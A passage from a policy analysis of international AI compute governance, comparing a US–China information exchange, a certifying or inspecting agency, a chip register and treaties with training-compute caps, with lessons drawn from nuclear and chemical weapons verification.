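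The exchange would still give negotiators a rough baseline, and a government that made a false declaration would run some risk of being caught, because it could not be sure how much the other's spies knew. The exchange would not cover the hypothetical run, since neither the developer nor the data centres are American or Chinese. It would also leave out smaller sites and, almost certainly, military ones.

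### An agency that certifies or inspects

An international agency could extend checks beyond the two leading countries. The two main designs differ in what the agency examines. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify a country's regulations and its enforcement of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would start with testing and common safeguards and later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

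Under certification, national regulators would do most of the work. The organisation would never need to see a company's model, which should reassure countries with valuable AI secrets. In the invented case, its auditors would check whether Malaysia and Brazil made data centres identify large customers, and whether the United Arab Emirates made developers report large training runs. A country with no suitable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

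Certified countries would put pressure on uncertified ones by refusing to sell them AI chips or to import goods that depended on uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues add that a country could be required to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. International sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the market.

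The export ban looks practical because so few companies make the chips. The import ban would be much harder to apply, because a customs officer can't tell by inspecting machine parts whether someone used an uncertified model to design them. Either ban would also be difficult to use against China, since it is already under American chip controls and makes some of its own chips.

Belfield's proposal relies on access to chips alone. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Members would begin with unique IDs and a chip registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later add security features to the chips. The chip register described above could therefore become the first phase of this scheme.

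The case for both designs weakens if compute becomes less important. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the largest training runs, and concedes that the scheme would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP suggests this change has begun. An agency that judged national regulation could adapt better than one that only counted chips, because it could add capability tests to its standards.

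Neither design has made much progress. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a summit could start a process to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Governments have held several AI summits since then without creating the organisation.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

The IAEA is the usual model for an inspecting agency. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Its inspectors compare a state's records of nuclear material with measurements, and aim to detect in time if a "significant quantity" goes missing. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

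This system works well for declared material but has failed several times to detect undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre in the 1980s and found its accounts in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Syria built what the IAEA later said was very likely a reactor, and the agency learned of it only after Israel bombed it in 2007.

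North Korea is a better example of inspection. In 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, but the IAEA's samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, though the agency could not stop the programme. After Iraq, governments agreed on an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take samples at more places. More than 140 states have accepted it.

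An agency for chips would have one advantage over the IAEA in that a secret programme would have fewer places to buy its equipment. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the specialised goods on the nuclear export lists has between six and 59 manufacturers.

In other ways, chips are harder to safeguard than nuclear material. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before. A state also needs special plants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb, but it can switch a data centre from answering customers' questions to training a model by loading different software. Finally, a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year.

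Unlike the earlier remedies, an agency would supply a common safety rule as well as information. It could also deal with the hypothetical run, provided Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all joined. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect progress there to be slower, so the agency might not cover the largest secret clusters.

### Treaties that limit training

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, decide how to count compute, and revise both when necessary. For models above the threshold, the institutes would run tests during development, with access to the models' inner workings, and accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer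 pause.

Leaving the number open lets experts adjust it as algorithms improve, but governments would have to sign without knowing how many of their companies the treaty would cover. The thresholds in other proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. One of these proposals, by Tolga Bilge, would also forbid all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra is almost 38 times that limit.

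MIRI's draft is much more specific. Its drafters call the numbers guesses that would need further study:

| What it applies to | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The state must declare it and place it in a monitored facility |
| Any training run | More than 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval in advance and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
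| Any training run | More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The cluster limit is meant to make a forbidden run on undeclared chips impractically slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

Each state would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a state could not hide chips by declaring them scrap.

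Under the draft, an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in writing. A run that size costs about $12,500 at the price per H100-hour used earlier, so university researchers in most countries would need permission from two foreign governments. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The invented run would be 20 times over the limit, and each of its data centres would hold more than 150 times the number of chips allowed in an undeclared cluster. However, the draft would not cover everything that matters. For example, DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a smaller model would probably fall below even the reporting threshold.

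### Why a low cap is hard to enforce

A lower cap requires inspectors to find smaller hidden sites. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, which gives the number of chips a state would have to hide:

| Cap on a training run | Hidden H100s that could exceed it within a year | How easily others could find them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 8,000 | Probably possible at around 10,000 |
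| 10^25 FLOP | About 800 | Unclear at around 1,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | Possibly quite difficult below 100 |

MIRI's cap is in the bottom row. Existing intelligence methods might support a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but a cap of 10^24 would need an almost complete inventory of chips. Governments have previously matched treaties to their ability to detect cheating. Scher and colleagues mention the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

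Better algorithms would make the limits out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to get the same assurance:

16 H100s ÷ 3^3 ≈ 0.6 of an H100 after three years

At that point, the treaty would have to cover single chips. The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI methods, while acknowledging that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could rely on interviews and whistleblowers. In a democracy, it would probably be harder to win support for that part of the agreement than for the chip register.

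*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes hardware controls that would reduce reliance on inspectors by letting a large cluster run above the threshold only with authorisation. Chips already in use lack such controls, so the method would have to wait for new or modified hardware.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can combine a ban with declarations based on quantity. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, and only for permitted purposes such as medical research. It must declare any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a common industrial chemical such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War, and inspectors can visit the factory if it makes more than 200 tonnes.

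The members declared 97 factories that had made chemical weapons and about 72,000 tonnes of the weapons themselves, and they had destroyed all the declared weapons by July 2023. The system worked much less well against a government that lied. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Syrian forces also used chlorine, which is too common in industry to be on the convention's lists. Ordinary commercial chips pose the same difficulty, because nearly all their uses are legitimate.

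Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have been afraid of revealing intelligence or of being wrong in public.

MIRI's draft seems weaker on this point. Its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Both would keep their own intelligence agencies, but other members would have little protection if the two countries cheated. It would clearly be better if inspections went ahead unless most members objected.

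Scher and colleagues recognise that there is no political will for their treaty yet, and that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. The United States and China would have to agree first. The draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force against countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway, which would make many other governments hesitate to sign.

### What each remedy would close

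The table assumes that the members of each arrangement mostly keep their promises.

| Gap | Common form | Chip register | US–China exchange | Agency | Treaty with low caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later owners of exported chips | No | Yes, for new chips | No | In part | Yes |
| Chips in the United States and allied countries | No | Yes, for new chips | Large American sites | In part | Yes |
| Chinese-made chips | No | Only if China joins | Large sites | Only if China joins | Yes |
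| Training runs split between countries | Between members | The hardware, not the run | No | Between members | Yes |
| Large models that developers never release | In part | No | Above the agreed threshold | In part | Yes |
| Hidden and military sites | No | Clues from missing chips | No | In part | In part |
| A baseline for limits on compute | No | In part | In part | In part | Yes |
| Common safety duties | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

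None of these arrangements fully covers hidden sites. A chip register may help most with them for its cost, because a country that wants to hide 20,000 chips would have to explain where they went.

### The order in which governments could build them

The chip register should probably come first, although the common form would be easier to agree on. Each year of delay adds to the stock of chips that someone must later find. If the register starts at the end of 2026, about 50 million H100-equivalents will predate it, or 130 million if it starts a year later and growth continues at the same rate. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the United States could begin alone with the Act's optional record of exported chips, then invite the other chip-making states to add theirs. Regulators could work on the common form at the same time, because it needs different officials and mostly different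 laws.

A US–China exchange could grow out of the alert channel once the two governments have decided who runs it. Advance notice of very large training runs would be a modest next step. The United States would first need a way to get that information from its own companies.

Research on verification also has to start well before a treaty. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips and building data centres that both sides trust among the tasks that need an early start. They also argue that good verification can make governments more willing to negotiate, so the research needs funding before a treaty exists.

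An agency could begin with a small group of countries that already have testing institutes and try out audits in a few willing data centres. Its members would need to agree on some standards before they could certify anyone. Caps would come last, and starting with a high cap that intelligence agencies could roughly check would be more realistic than starting with 10^24 FLOP.

A serious accident could upset this order by making governments want a cap immediately. MIRI's proposal allows 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which would be very little time for a country with no records. A country that had kept a chip register for several years could start from that list.
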